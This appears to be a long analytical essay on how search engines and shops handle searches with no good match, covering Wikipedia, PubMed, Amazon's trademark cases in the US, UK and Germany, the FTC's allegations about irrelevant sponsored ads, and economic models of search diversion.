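If a search on Wikipedia exactly matches a title, the reader goes straight to that article. Otherwise the reader sees a results page, with spelling corrections at the top, according to Wikipedia's help page on searching. When nothing matches, the page shown in Wikipedia's guide *How to create a page* says "There were no results matching the query" and "You may create the page," followed by the missing title in red. Clicking the title opens a blank page, although only people with an account can create an article. French Wikipedia also links to other languages and sister projects when a search finds nothing.

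Often Wikipedia has no article with the title a reader searches for, but other articles contain the words. An old bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator gives the software's default message for this case, which is that there is no page titled "Dollar Index" and the reader can create it. Articles that mention the words come after this two-line message, so the substitution is disclosed.

English Wikipedia had replaced those two lines with a not-found notice so long that it pushed the results off the screen. The person who filed the report thought the search had failed, then scrolled down, found "adequate search results" and apologized. A developer replied that the "horrible whole-screen misleading messages really need to go."

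The invitation to create a page can also mislead, because editors delete articles on subjects they consider not notable, which roughly means that independent sources have written too little about them. Many of the most common failed searches were for pornography and internet memes that editors had already rejected, so an engineer said these searches got no results "on purpose."

Some editors hoped to use failed searches as a list of articles to write. In *Provide a list of zero-result searches*, Papez asked Wikimedia to publish the terms and how often people had searched for them. The foundation declined, mainly for privacy reasons. Jones wrote in 2016 that someone had been searching for long lists of real addresses in Las Vegas, and Wikimedia had already had to withdraw search data it released in 2012. The list would also have been less useful than it sounds, because only 281 of roughly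 7 million different failed searches on English Wikipedia in one month came from at least 100 internet addresses.

### How PubMed changes a search

PubMed broadens most searches before it runs them, in a process called automatic term mapping. The National Library of Medicine's *Phrase Searching in PubMed Tutorial* uses the example of "failure to thrive," a medical term for poor growth in a child. If a user types it without quotation marks, PubMed looks for records that meet any of three conditions:

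- The record carries the subject heading "failure to thrive." These headings come from MeSH, a standard vocabulary that the library uses to label papers.
- The words "failure" and "thrive" both appear somewhere in the record.
- The exact phrase appears somewhere in the record.

Mapping a phrase to a heading helps when authors use different words for the same thing. A National Library of Medicine training article notes that a search for "heart attack" also finds papers labeled "Myocardial Infarction." But the NYU Health Sciences Library warns that the process sometimes adds irrelevant terms and can make a search harder to reproduce. PubMed doesn't show these additions above the results, so users have to open the search details to see them.

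Quotation marks turn the mapping off, and PubMed looks for the phrase in its phrase index, a list of phrases that appear in its records. If the phrase isn't on the list, PubMed splits it and searches for the separate words. The National Library of Medicine's *Module 2* gives the example of "dog wheelchair," which PubMed splits with a warning in the search details. A paper about a dog whose owner uses a wheelchair could then match.

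PubMed also puts a message above the results, "Quoted phrase not found," so this is disclosed substitution too. But users will probably take the message as a statement about the medical literature, when it is only true of PubMed's index. *Pubmed Prompts on Errors in your Searches*, from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center's library, explains that PubMed doesn't index every phrase. Papers containing "chemoradiotherapy side effects" may exist even when PubMed says it didn't find the phrase.

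The substitution can also seriously harm a search. If PubMed has no record of one word in a quoted phrase, it searches for the remaining words alone. The University of Nebraska's *Search PubMed, Check Messages, Look at Subsets* says this tends to cause problems with drug names, and tells students to remove any multiword drug name that PubMed lists as not found.

PubMed also shows a message when it ignores an unmatched parenthesis or a mistyped instruction. It can't warn about a mistake that still makes a valid search. If someone leaves out the word OR between two synonyms, PubMed treats the space as AND and returns only the papers that contain both, without a warning.

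When a search finds nothing, PubMed displays "No results were found." It may add a note that it ran the search without automatic term mapping because there were no results.

### What an empty result tells a medical reviewer

An empty search result can be a finding for someone reviewing the medical literature. A systematic review tries to collect every study on a question, using a search that other researchers can repeat. If nobody has tested a treatment in children, doctors need to know that, and the gap may be a reason to run a trial. Researchers sometimes publish "empty reviews," which report that no study met their criteria.

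How much an empty result tells the reviewer depends on how good the search was. Let p be the chance, before searching, that PubMed contains a relevant study, and r the chance that the search would find at least one if so. After an empty result, the chance that PubMed contains one anyway is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before searching, that a relevant study exists. If the search would find such a study 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to about 9%. If the search would find it only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 38%. Broadening a search can therefore make an empty result more informative. Finding nothing after PubMed has also searched for the subject heading and the separate words is better evidence that no relevant study exists than finding nothing for one exact phrase.

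Splitting a quoted phrase has a different effect. The reviewer searches for a particular phrase and gets a list of papers that contain its words, perhaps in unrelated contexts. Without the message above the list, the reviewer could easily think the papers contain the phrase itself.

PubMed does let users get an empty result when an exact phrase is absent. The National Library of Medicine's *Phrase Searching in PubMed Tutorial* (2024) tells users to join a phrase's words with hyphens and put the whole phrase in quotation marks if they need to know whether it appears anywhere in PubMed. This stops PubMed from splitting the phrase.

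Even that zero means only that no record matched the search wording. A reviewer who finds nothing for "hourly injection" may have missed a trial that used the phrase "injected every 60 minutes." PubMed also doesn't cover every journal, so reviewers usually repeat the search in other databases, such as Embase, before they report that no study exists.

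## Amazon: a search for a watch it does not sell

Amazon showed other brands to shoppers who searched for the MTM Special Ops, a military-style watch that had never been on sale there, without telling them it didn't have the watch. The watch's maker, Multi Time Machine, sued for trademark infringement. A US appeals court ruled against Amazon in July 2015, then ruled for it that October on the same facts. The judges disagreed about whether a shop that offers other brands must also tell shoppers that it doesn't have the one they asked for.

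### What the shopper saw

Multi Time Machine's watches cost from several hundred to two thousand dollars, and the company kept them off Amazon to maintain an exclusive image. The opinions in the Ninth Circuit's *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon.com* (2015) describe Amazon's results page for the search "mtm special ops". The phrase stayed in the search box, appeared again in quotation marks underneath, and appeared a third time in a suggestion to search for "mtm special ops watch". Below that, a gray bar read "Showing 10 Results".

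The results included watches by Luminox, Chase-Durer, TAWATEC and Modus, each with a photograph and the maker's name written twice. The sixth result was a survival handbook and the tenth was a novel called *The Moses Expedition*. Nothing on the page stated that Amazon didn't carry MTM watches.

Amazon mixed two kinds of result in one list. Some came from ordinary word matching, which could bring up a television show called *Special Ops Mission*. Others came from what Amazon called Behavior Based Search, which showed shoppers a product if enough earlier shoppers had made the same search and then viewed or bought it. When a brand is missing, a method like this can reinforce the substitutes it shows. Shoppers who can't find an MTM watch may click on a Luminox, which makes the software more likely to show Luminox to the next person who searches for MTM.

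Two rival shops, Overstock and Buy.com, reported no results for the same search and then listed competing watches, according to Amazon Sellers Lawyer's *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon.com*, a law firm's page that reproduces the July opinion. Overstock's page read "Sorry, your search: 'mtm special ops' returned no results." Both shops disclosed the substitution, though they presumably wanted to sell watches as much as Amazon did. The opinions don't compare the three shops' sales, so we can't tell whether the message reduced sales at Overstock and Buy.com.

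By June 2015, while the appeal was pending, Amazon's page for this search had changed to "9 results for 'mtm special ops'", which suggests a match more strongly than "Showing 10 Results" did. A separate Amazon page, which shoppers could reach through Google, claimed "a large collection of mtm special ops watch products". Judge Carlos Bea called the claim "flatly untrue", and Amazon had removed the page by October. The lawsuit concerned the older results page, so neither of these pages decided the case.

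### The July ruling and the October reversal

US trademark law forbids using a brand name in a way that is likely to confuse buyers about who made a product or whether two companies are connected. Multi Time Machine relied on the doctrine of initial interest confusion, under which a seller can infringe a trademark by attracting shoppers through confusion, even if they learn the truth before they buy.

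The trial judge had ruled for Amazon without a trial, which a judge may do only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. So the three appeals judges were deciding only whether the question of shopper confusion should go to a jury.

In July the court voted two to one to send the case to a jury. Bea, who wrote the opinion, thought a shopper who read "MTM" three times and then saw a Luminox might believe the companies were related. This is plausible because one company often makes both an expensive brand and a cheaper one. Honda makes Acura cars, and Timex makes watches for Versace. The shopper might then look into buying a Luminox instead of leaving to find an MTM elsewhere. Bea was not sure this happened, and later wrote that Multi Time Machine "might well lose" before a jury.

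Judge Barry Silverman dissented in July. In October the third judge, Gordon Quist, sided with him, and Silverman's view became the law. The new opinion gives four main reasons:

- Amazon labeled every item with its maker's name and a photograph, and none of the labels included "MTM".
- People who spend several hundred dollars on a watch, and are used to shopping online, read the labels.
- Some of the results were books, which nobody would take for MTM watches.
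- Multi Time Machine had no evidence that any customer had been confused. Its president testified that a man named Eric had called the page "confusing", but nothing showed that Eric was a potential customer.

Multi Time Machine argued that Amazon should have to say it didn't sell MTM watches before suggesting others. The court disagreed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016, which left the October ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly on search advertising, siding with an Arizona law firm that had bought Google ads on a rival firm's name.

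Amazon's own evidence about confusion was weak too. It reported that people who searched for "Luminox" were 21 times as likely to buy a Luminox as people who searched for "MTM Special Ops". We would expect a large gap whether or not the second group was confused, because the first group had asked for a Luminox. Bea also pointed out that same-day sales would miss confused shoppers who took a few days to decide on such an expensive purchase. A better test would have shown shoppers the page with or without a notice, then asked them what they thought Amazon sold.

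The October opinion is convincing about who made each watch, but less so about whether shoppers could tell from the page that Amazon had no MTM watches. Silverman wrote that anyone who can read English would see that Amazon carries only the brands listed. Amazon carried many brands that weren't among those ten results, so he presumably meant that a shopper would notice that MTM was missing and conclude that Amazon didn't sell it. With only ten results, many shoppers probably would. But the page might have looked the same if the watch had been out of stock or if a seller had listed it under another name, so a shopper who wanted to be sure would have had to keep searching.

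The books helped Amazon in court and may have helped shoppers too, because a novel among the watches is a sign that the search has gone wrong. A page of ten well-chosen military watches would have been more useful to someone open to other brands, but would have given less warning to someone who wanted an MTM. As search engines get better at finding close substitutes, shoppers will get fewer of these accidental warnings.

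### "No Coke. Pepsi."

Silverman's July dissent begins with a *Saturday Night Live* sketch from 1978. A customer in a Chicago diner orders a Coke, and John Belushi, at the counter, replies, "No Coke. Pepsi." Silverman asked whether anyone would seriously say that the diner had violated Coke's trademark. In the October opinion, the court kept the comparison and called Amazon's page "not unlike" this exchange.

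Bea had already answered this in a footnote to the July opinion. Belushi's reply begins with "No Coke", which tells the customer that Coke isn't available. Overstock and Buy.com told their customers the equivalent, but Bea wrote that Amazon "does not say 'No MTM.'"

Bea is right about this. Amazon acted more like a waiter who, asked for a Coke, silently puts down a can of Pepsi with the label facing the customer. The label shows who made the drink, so Silverman's conclusion about trademark confusion may still hold. But the customer still doesn't know whether the diner has any Coke, a question Belushi answers in the sketch before he mentions Pepsi.

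The comparison has another weakness. Almost everyone knows that Coke and Pepsi are rivals, so they wouldn't mistake one for a version of the other. Far fewer people know whether MTM and Luminox are connected. A diner customer can also ask a follow-up question and get an answer in seconds. Amazon's shopper could only search again, and Amazon's suggested search was "mtm special ops watch".

### What an English judge made of the missing message

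In England, Amazon lost a similar case in 2014. Lush, a cosmetics company, had chosen not to sell on Amazon's UK site, partly to protect its reputation for ethical trading. When a shopper typed "lu", Amazon's menu offered "lush bath bombs". Shoppers who chose it saw similar-looking products from other makers. SCL's *Lush v Amazon* (2014) reprints much of the first judgment, by John Baldwin, a deputy High Court judge.

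Under European trademark law, which then applied in England, the test was whether a reasonably attentive internet user could tell without difficulty that the goods didn't come from the brand's owner. Baldwin decided that the average shopper could not. Shoppers would expect from the menu to find Lush bath bombs, and there was "no overt indication whatsoever" that Amazon didn't have them. Amazon argued that shoppers would soon work it out from the products themselves, but Baldwin replied that Amazon was relying on "the wit of the consumer to get himself out of the trap".

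The missing message was not enough by itself to make Amazon liable. The Law Gazette describes another group of advertisements, which Amazon ran on Google for people searching for Lush. These also didn't mention that Amazon had no Lush products, but they didn't use the name Lush, and Baldwin found that they did not infringe. Amazon infringed where it used the name in a way that led shoppers to expect Lush products and then did not correct that expectation.

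Amazon's software could already tell shoppers that a search had found nothing. If a shopper mistyped the brand as "lsuh", the page said that the search "did not match any products" and asked whether the shopper meant "lush". It then showed similar products by another maker as the results for "lush", without saying that Amazon had nothing from Lush.

According to the High Court's second judgment in *Cosmetic Warriors Ltd & Anor v Amazon.co.uk Ltd & Anor* (2014), Amazon argued that it couldn't report "no results found" for "lush" because it legitimately sold other products with that name, such as Lush Hair Extensions. A program that matches words can't easily tell one Lush from another. But Amazon could have added a line explaining that the bath products on the page were not made by Lush, and Baldwin noted that Amazon had offered no evidence that this would be difficult.

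Baldwin went further and wrote that Amazon clearly "did not, for commercial reasons, want to do this." This is better evidence of a commercial motive than anything in the American case, because it comes from a judge who had heard Amazon's witnesses at trial. But he partly inferred the motive from what Amazon failed to say. The judgment cites no internal document in which Amazon considered and rejected a notice, and it doesn't estimate how much a notice would have reduced sales. Amazon said it wanted to give customers the widest choice, which could explain why it showed other brands, but not why it didn't tell customers that they were other brands.

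In the American case, customers and vendors had complained to Amazon about odd results for products it didn't carry, and one employee noted that explaining Behavior Based Search to the public might attract unwanted scrutiny. Judge Bea thought a jury could take Amazon's inaction as a sign that it meant to confuse people. But it is easy to read too much into the employee's remark, which was about how the search engine worked. Amazon could keep that private and still tell customers that it didn't stock a brand.

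### German rulings on mixed results

The German ruling closest to the American case came from an appeals court in Cologne in November 2015, a month after Amazon won in California. Wolters Kluwer's *Trademark violations by Amazon's internal search engine* summarizes it. Shoppers who searched Amazon for Maxnomic, a brand of office furniture, saw only other makers' products. The court ruled against Amazon. It accepted that a customer who asks for one brand may expect a seller to recommend others too, but said the customer would not expect the seller to offer only competitors' goods without at least mentioning that the brand was not in stock.

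The two courts applied different tests. In the US, Multi Time Machine (MTM) had to show that confusion was probable, not just possible. In Europe, a brand owner can win by showing that shoppers could tell who made the goods only with difficulty, so the seller has to do more to make this clear. The different tests may partly explain why the Lush and MTM rulings differed, and so may the products. People take less care when buying a bath bomb than when buying a watch that costs several hundred dollars, and the substitutes for Lush products looked much like the originals.

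Ortlieb, a German maker of waterproof bicycle bags, brought two cases that reached Germany's highest civil court. Ortlieb doesn't sell on Amazon either, but Amazon and independent sellers offered its bags there. On October 9, 2014, a search for "Ortlieb" on Amazon's German site returned 1,129 results, only some of them Ortlieb bags. A Munich court had held that Amazon could reasonably be expected to program its search so that a brand name returned only that brand's products. It thought the mixed list harmed the trademark even if shoppers could see that some of the bags came from other makers.

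The Bundesgerichtshof's *ORTLIEB* (2018) overturned this decision and sent the case back. The court agreed that Amazon was itself using the name, because Amazon's software, not the sellers, chose the results. But it held that the mixed list would infringe only if a normally informed and reasonably attentive user could not tell, or could tell only with difficulty, whose bags they were. This limit seems sensible, because under the Munich approach shoppers could have lost useful alternatives even when the labels were clear.

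Ortlieb won the second case. Kluwer Trademark Blog's *Germany strict rules for search engine advertising by online marketplaces* (2019) describes Google ads with the text "Ortlieb bicycle bag" that led to a list of bags by Ortlieb and other makers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Ortlieb versus Amazon* (2019), Amazon may show other makers' products when someone searches on its own site, but it may not use an ad that names only Ortlieb to bring people to a mixed list. Amazon's ad led shoppers to expect only Ortlieb bags, whereas someone who types a brand into a general shop's search box creates that expectation themselves.

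### Trademark law protects the brand

In all these cases the brand's owner or licensee brought the complaint. A shopper who wasted an evening looking for an MTM watch on Amazon couldn't have sued under the same law, the Lanham Act, which is the main federal trademark statute. In 2014 the US Supreme Court said that even a consumer who has been tricked into buying a disappointing product can't sue for false advertising under the Act, which protects businesses from harm to their sales or reputation.

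Many failed searches don't involve a rival's trademark, such as when the quilter on eBay gets the wrong patterns or when a shop substitutes one size of music player for another from the same company.

A company can also comply with trademark law without helping the shopper. After losing to Lush, Amazon removed "lush" from its related searches and from parts of its drop-down menu. Baldwin observed that Amazon had done nothing else to make clear whose products it was showing. The changes made shoppers less likely to expect to find Lush, but those who searched for it anyway still weren't told that Amazon didn't sell it.

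Lush had asked the court to make Amazon display a notice headed "Lush Cosmetics are not available on Amazon". Baldwin refused because he thought a notice about a court decision shouldn't contain commercial statements. He instead ordered Amazon to display "Amazon infringed Lush trade marks", with a link to the judgment, for a month on every results page for a Lush search. He suspended the order in case the Court of Appeal agreed to hear an appeal. If the notice had appeared, it would not have told shoppers whether Amazon sold Lush products.

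### Whether consumer law fills the gap

A duty to the shopper would most likely come from consumer law. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's guides define bait advertising as an attractive but insincere offer of a product that the seller doesn't really want to sell, made in order to switch the customer to something else. Under the guides, a seller breaks the law by winning the first contact through deception, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. This rule resembles initial interest confusion, except that it protects the buyer.

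Amazon's results page is a poor fit for these guides, because it never offered an MTM watch and Amazon would presumably have been happy to sell one if it had any. The page that claimed "a large collection" of MTM watches is a better fit, or at least a plausible case of ordinary false advertising. The Commission can also act against an omission if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. But clear labels would be a good defense there too, and only the Commission can enforce that law. State laws let shoppers sue, but often only if they can show a loss. California's unfair competition law, for example, requires a loss of money or property, so someone who looks at the wrong watches for ten minutes and leaves without buying one could not sue under it.

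The European Union has a broader rule. Its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders from leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. In a 2013 case about a supermarket that had advertised a laptop it didn't have available, the EU's highest court held that deciding to enter the shop counts as such a decision. By the same reasoning, deciding to stay on a website and open a product page should count too.

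A shopper could therefore argue that they would have gone elsewhere if Amazon had told them it didn't sell the brand. But the directive judges practices by their effect on an average, reasonably observant consumer, so although it changes who can complain, it changes less about what they have to prove. A court that thought the product labels made the brands clear would probably reject the claim, as the Ninth Circuit rejected Multi Time Machine's.

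The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always illegal, but the entries on bait advertising apply only when a trader has invited people to buy a product at a stated price, and a shop states no price for a brand it has never listed. Another entry bans promoting a lookalike product in a way that deliberately misleads people about who made it. That might have covered the bath bombs, but a claimant would have to prove that Amazon misled people on purpose.

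Since 2022, online marketplaces in the EU have also had to explain the main factors behind their rankings and label results that sellers have paid for. An explanation of Behavior Based Search might have satisfied some of the people who complained to Amazon about strange results, but it wouldn't have told anyone that Amazon didn't sell the MTM watch. Britain replaced its version of the 2005 rules in April 2025, and its competition authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. That makes the rules more expensive to break, but it doesn't add a specific duty to report a failed search.

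### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU's next chance to add one is the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission scheduled for proposal in the last quarter of 2026. A 2024 Commission review found that existing consumer law was only partly effective online. The 2025 public consultation on the act covered manipulative page design, addictive features, unfair personalization, influencer marketing and misleading prices.

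Failed searches weren't a separate topic, but a ban on deceptive design could cover some of them. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms from deceiving users through the design of their pages, but it exempts practices that the 2005 directive covers, which include most of what a shop does to sell things. A new ban without this exemption could apply to a page that repeats a brand's name three times above a list of its competitors. That would depend on the ban's wording and on whether regulators treated leaving out a "nothing found" message as a form of design.

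A narrower rule could require a shop to tell customers when none of the results has the brand or model number they searched for. This would be easier to follow and enforce. In the MTM case, Amazon already labeled each watch with its maker, so it could easily have checked the labels against the search. The Lush example shows, however, that software would sometimes confuse two brands with the same name. Extending the rule to a search such as "warm coat for Scotland" would be much harder, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the shop had found one.

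## Amazon: advertisements that do not match the search

Amazon showed Luminox watches to people searching for MTM because its software predicted that they might buy one. It also shows products whose sellers pay for placement. These advertisements appear among the ordinary results and look much like them apart from a small label. In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon knowingly showed advertisements that had little to do with the search, because they brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

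### How a poor match earns money

Amazon usually earns money from an ordinary result only if somebody buys the product. With a sponsored result, it also earns a fee each time a shopper clicks, even if the shopper immediately sees that it's the wrong product and goes back. Since an empty slot earns nothing, a poor match is worth showing if a few people click on it and it doesn't reduce sales elsewhere on the page too much.

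Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon puts a badly matched advertisement at the top of 1,000 searches, ten shoppers click on it, and the seller pays $1 per click. Amazon collects $10. If it makes $3 on an ordinary sale, it makes money overall as long as the advertisement prevents no more than three sales.

Sellers limit this somewhat, because they don't want to pay for clicks from people who were looking for something else. But a seller who pays $1 per click and makes $20 on each sale breaks even if one click in 20 leads to a purchase. An advertisement can therefore be wrong for 95% of the people who click on it without losing the seller money.

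The label on a sponsored result shows that a seller paid for the position, but not that the product differs from what the shopper searched for. Most of these searches do return results, and Amazon may well have what the shopper wants. If it does, the advertisement pushes that product further down the page.

### What the FTC alleges

According to a less-redacted version of the FTC's complaint, filed in November 2023, Amazon's staff used the word "defects" for advertisements that were irrelevant or only tangentially relevant to a search. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told senior executives in late 2014 "to go big, very big" on advertising. Two years later he allegedly ordered the advertising team to allow more irrelevant advertisements, because they brought in more income than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. At one meeting, the FTC alleges, he told executives to accept more defects.

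According to the FTC, the top of Amazon's results page had become one large advertisement by 2017. Over one year, the share of desktop searches with an advertisement there more than doubled, and the share of phone searches with one more than quintupled.

One executive collected examples of the results and sent them to colleagues. A search for a T-shirt of the Seahawks, Seattle's football team, brought up an advertisement for a T-shirt of the Lakers, a Los Angeles basketball team. The first sponsored result for "water bottles" was buck urine, which hunters use as a scent. Software easily makes mistakes like the first one because both products are sports team shirts, but few Seahawks fans would accept a Lakers shirt as a substitute.

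The FTC describes several internal tests and studies:

- Experiments showed that even when the rate of defects rose, advertising income still increased Amazon's overall profit.
- A study by the business development team found that showing more advertisements "decreases purchase rates and increases search abandonment."
- Engineers found a small but statistically detectable short-term fall in the number of customers who bought something when advertisements were prominent. The FTC takes this one from press reports.
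- In 2018, Amazon's economists found that sponsored products had a higher median price than the ordinary results next to them, and that some cost at least twice as much.

The FTC had to black out the most useful numbers, including the rise in defects, the gain in profit and the difference in price. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Amazon gained or how many more bad advertisements it tolerated in exchange.

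The second study reportedly concluded that advertising income "vastly outweighed" the harm in the short term. But Google's researchers found that poor advertisements teach people to ignore later ones, which a short experiment would miss. The FTC argues, in effect, that the long-term damage never came: Amazon's sales kept growing at double-digit rates, and it didn't lose many shoppers to rivals. However, sales could have grown for other reasons, such as faster delivery, and might have grown more with better search results.

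Some employees proposed limits on advertising, which they called guardrails, to protect shoppers. The FTC alleges that Amazon consistently rejected them, and that senior executives gave "clear guidance" that search relevance should not constrain advertising. But it also alleges that Amazon changed its advertising auction to include a "cost of defect", which suggests that the company was not indifferent to bad matches.

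The two claims are compatible. A cost of defect makes an irrelevant advertisement less likely to win, while a guardrail would keep it off the page whatever the seller bid. In the invented example, an advertisement that brings in $10 and loses three sales worth a total of $9 would still run under a cost of defect because it makes a dollar, but a guardrail would block it.

If these quotations mean what the FTC says, they show Amazon employees weighing lost sales against advertising income in writing. That would be better evidence of a commercial motive than the Lush judgment, in which the judge partly inferred Amazon's reasons from its silence. But the FTC chose the quotations to make its case, and many are only a few words long.

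### Amazon's answer

In a statement quoted by Vice, Amazon called the claim that executives encouraged defects "grossly misleading and taken out of context." When the FTC brought a separate lawsuit in 2026 over what Amazon charged its advertisers, the company similarly wrote that a stray email doesn't show what a team intended or even what it collectively thought.

The 2026 lawsuit is about the price of advertisements, not whether they match the search, but in its response Amazon explained how it now chooses them. Hundreds of thousands of advertisements may compete for one search. The software removes the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then scores each on a combination of relevance and the seller's bid. The bid must also exceed a minimum price.

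Amazon reports that about 92% of the sponsored products it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that the winner's bid was typically about the 128th highest. It also estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements for things they would consider clicking on or buying than if it ranked advertisements by bid.

These figures are good evidence that relevance now strongly affects which advertisements appear. They are weaker evidence that the advertisements match what people searched for, because the comparison is with an auction that goes by price alone, which is easy to beat. A comparison with a page that has no advertisement in that position would be more useful to shoppers. Amazon's models also base relevance partly on how likely a shopper is to engage with the product, and people sometimes click on things they didn't search for. Amazon doesn't explain whether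 it leaves a slot empty when no advertisement is a good match.

Amazon began testing these relevance models in 2014 and was using them across all its store advertising by 2019. The FTC dates the order to allow more irrelevant advertisements to about 2016, so search results could have been as bad as it alleges and have improved since.

Amazon also gives a reason for showing people products they didn't search for. Its ordinary results used to favor established products with many reviews, which hid new ones. People who searched for phone charging cables saw cables that had sold well for years, and advertising introduced them to portable charging banks. A charging bank is a near-miss substitute that could help someone whose phone keeps dying on the train, but not someone who already owns one and has lost the cable.

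*Sponsored is the New Organic* (Gummadi, 2024), an outside audit of Amazon, simulated 4,800 searches in four countries and collected about 2 million ordinary results and 638,000 sponsored ones. Some products that ranked below 100th in the ordinary results appeared as advertisements above the first ordinary result. In most cases, these top advertisements were for products that were more expensive and of poorer quality than the top ordinary results.

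A product may rank low in the ordinary results because it is new and has few reviews, as Amazon argues, so a low rank doesn't prove that it is a poor match. This defense is weaker for the finding on price. Amazon describes advertising as a way for shoppers to discover more affordable alternatives, but the advertisements at the top of the page were mostly more expensive.

### Where the lawsuit stands

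Judge John Chun, in Seattle, allowed the FTC's case to proceed in autumn 2024 but dismissed a few claims that states had added (Fortune, 2024). At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling doesn't confirm any of them.

Chun will decide the case without a jury. The first trial will cover only whether Amazon broke the law, according to Courthouse News, and remedies would come later. It was due to start in October 2026, but MLex reports a new date of March 29, 2027. That date may also slip. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, a California judge had called the January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic, which led the two sides to argue in October over whether to keep the March date.

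Both sides have also asked Chun to settle parts of the dispute before trial. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that they answered each other's requests on November 25 and that their final replies are due on December 23. Much of their argument concerns Amazon's rules on sellers' prices. In the 2023 complaint, the FTC used the irrelevant advertisements mainly to show that Amazon has monopoly power, so Chun could rule for either side without deciding how closely an advertisement has to match a search.

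### The theory of search diversion

Economists had modeled this behavior before the FTC sued. Hagiu and Jullien set out the basic version in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), where they define search diversion as inducing people to search more than they would like. In the model, one intermediary links shoppers to two stores. Each shopper prefers one store, and the intermediary knows which. It earns a fee for every visit to either store and chooses how often to send shoppers to their preferred store first.

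Shoppers decide how much to search by weighing their own effort against what they expect to find. They don't count the money that a store and the intermediary make from their visit, so from the intermediary's point of view they search too little. The intermediary gets an extra visit by sending them to the wrong store first. But shoppers expect this, and some stop using the intermediary.

In an example with invented numbers, a hundred shoppers want one product, which is worth $8 to each of them. The site also has another product, worth $2 to each. Looking at a product takes effort, which is equivalent to losing almost nothing for some shoppers and up to $10 for others, spread evenly across the hundred.

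If the site shows the right product first, the 80 shoppers whose effort costs less than $8 per look will use the site, and 20 of them will look at the other product as well. If the site always shows the wrong product first, shoppers have to look at both products to get $10 of value, so only the 50 whose effort costs less than $5 per look will use it.

| | Right product first | Wrong product first |
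|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who use the site | 80 | 50 |
| Clicks on the right product | 80 | 50 |
| Clicks on the wrong product | 20 | 50 |
| Income if both pay $1 per click | $100 | $100 |
| Income if the wrong product pays $1.50 | $110 | $125 |
| Income if the wrong product pays 50 cents | $90 | $75 |

In this example, diversion gains the site nothing when both products earn it the same amount per click. It raises revenue when the wrong product earns more per click, as a sponsored one can. At $1.50 per click, diversion earns the site an extra $15, but the total value to shoppers, after subtracting their effort, falls by $90, from $340 to $250. Hagiu and Jullien found something similar in an earlier paper, *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, where an intermediary is more likely to make search worse if the lesser-known store pays it more.

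Loss of traffic is the main restraint on the site, and it works only if shoppers know what to expect. If all 80 arrived expecting the right product first and found the wrong one, each would have to look twice, and the site would get 160 clicks instead of 100, at least until they learned. This gives the site another reason not to tell shoppers that a result doesn't match.

Access fees are a second restraint. In Hagiu and Jullien's 2009 draft, these fees reduce diversion but usually don't end it. The draft eliminates diversion only where an intermediary controls all access to the stores, charges shoppers a fee and subsidizes their searching. Amazon charges for Prime, but anyone can search the site for free, and Prime members are also paying for delivery and television. Few of them would cancel over a bad search result, so this restraint is probably weak.

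In the model, diversion can also help shoppers, because a store that receives visitors who don't especially want its products may have to lower its prices to sell to them. The FTC alleges that Amazon's advertisements raise prices instead, because sellers who have to buy them pass on the cost. The basic model can't capture this because it takes the fees as given.

### Whether poor search is a sign of monopoly

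The FTC calls the ability to make a service worse and still profit "a hallmark of monopoly power", because in a competitive market, shoppers who got a Lakers shirt would go to another shop.

Hagiu and Jullien's 2011 model can't test this because it includes only one intermediary. But the temptation in the model comes from earning a fee for each visit, which a small shop with many rivals can also charge. Irrelevant advertisements alone therefore don't show that a company is a monopolist.

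The FTC's case would be stronger if evidence showed that shoppers noticed the worse results, disliked them and stayed because they had nowhere better to go. The rise in abandoned searches suggests that they noticed. Amazon's continued growth shows that many stayed, but not why. They may have felt trapped, or thought that low prices and quick delivery were worth some scrolling. The FTC argues that Prime makes leaving harder, because members who have already paid for delivery concentrate their shopping on Amazon.

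### When showing an absence sells

According to the FTC, Amazon sometimes withheld results it could have shown, which suggests that companies don't simply dislike empty space. Its results pages used to include a box with the product that outside reviewers, such as the *New York Times*'s Wirecutter, recommended. After Amazon bought the doorbell maker Ring, Ring's staff complained that the box showed recommendations for other companies' doorbells. Amazon then allegedly decided that where it sold a product of its own, it would show the box only if the recommendation included that product. For example, a search for "tablets" would bring up no expert recommendation unless the recommendation included a Kindle.

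Some hotel booking sites placed sold-out hotels among their search results to pressure people to book more quickly, according to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. In February 2019 the authority announced that six sites, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and trivago, had agreed to change how they sold rooms and not to use this practice. Not every site had used it, the six didn't admit to breaking the law, and no court ruled on the practice.

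This is hard to explain with a simple version of the diversion theory. A full hotel pays no commission, so the site earns nothing when a traveler looks at it. The site benefits from the notice only if it makes travelers think the other hotels are likely to fill up too. If giving a full hotel a place on the page loses the site two bookings, the notice is worthwhile when it hurries more than two other people into booking.

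The hotel notice differs from the MTM watch case in what the customer is likely to do next. A customer who reads that Amazon has no MTM watches may leave for a shop that sells them, while someone who reads that one hotel in Lisbon is full still needs a bed there and can see available rooms just below the notice. We would therefore expect a site that wants sales to hide the missing watches and show the full hotel, even though both statements are true.

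Sold-out notices can also be useful. A traveler looking for a particular hotel saves time by learning that it has no rooms on those dates, and a flexible traveler learns something about how busy the city is. The notice is just as useful if the hotel appears where it would normally rank. The authority objected to sites that chose the position to create pressure.

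## Google: counting searches and warning of poor results

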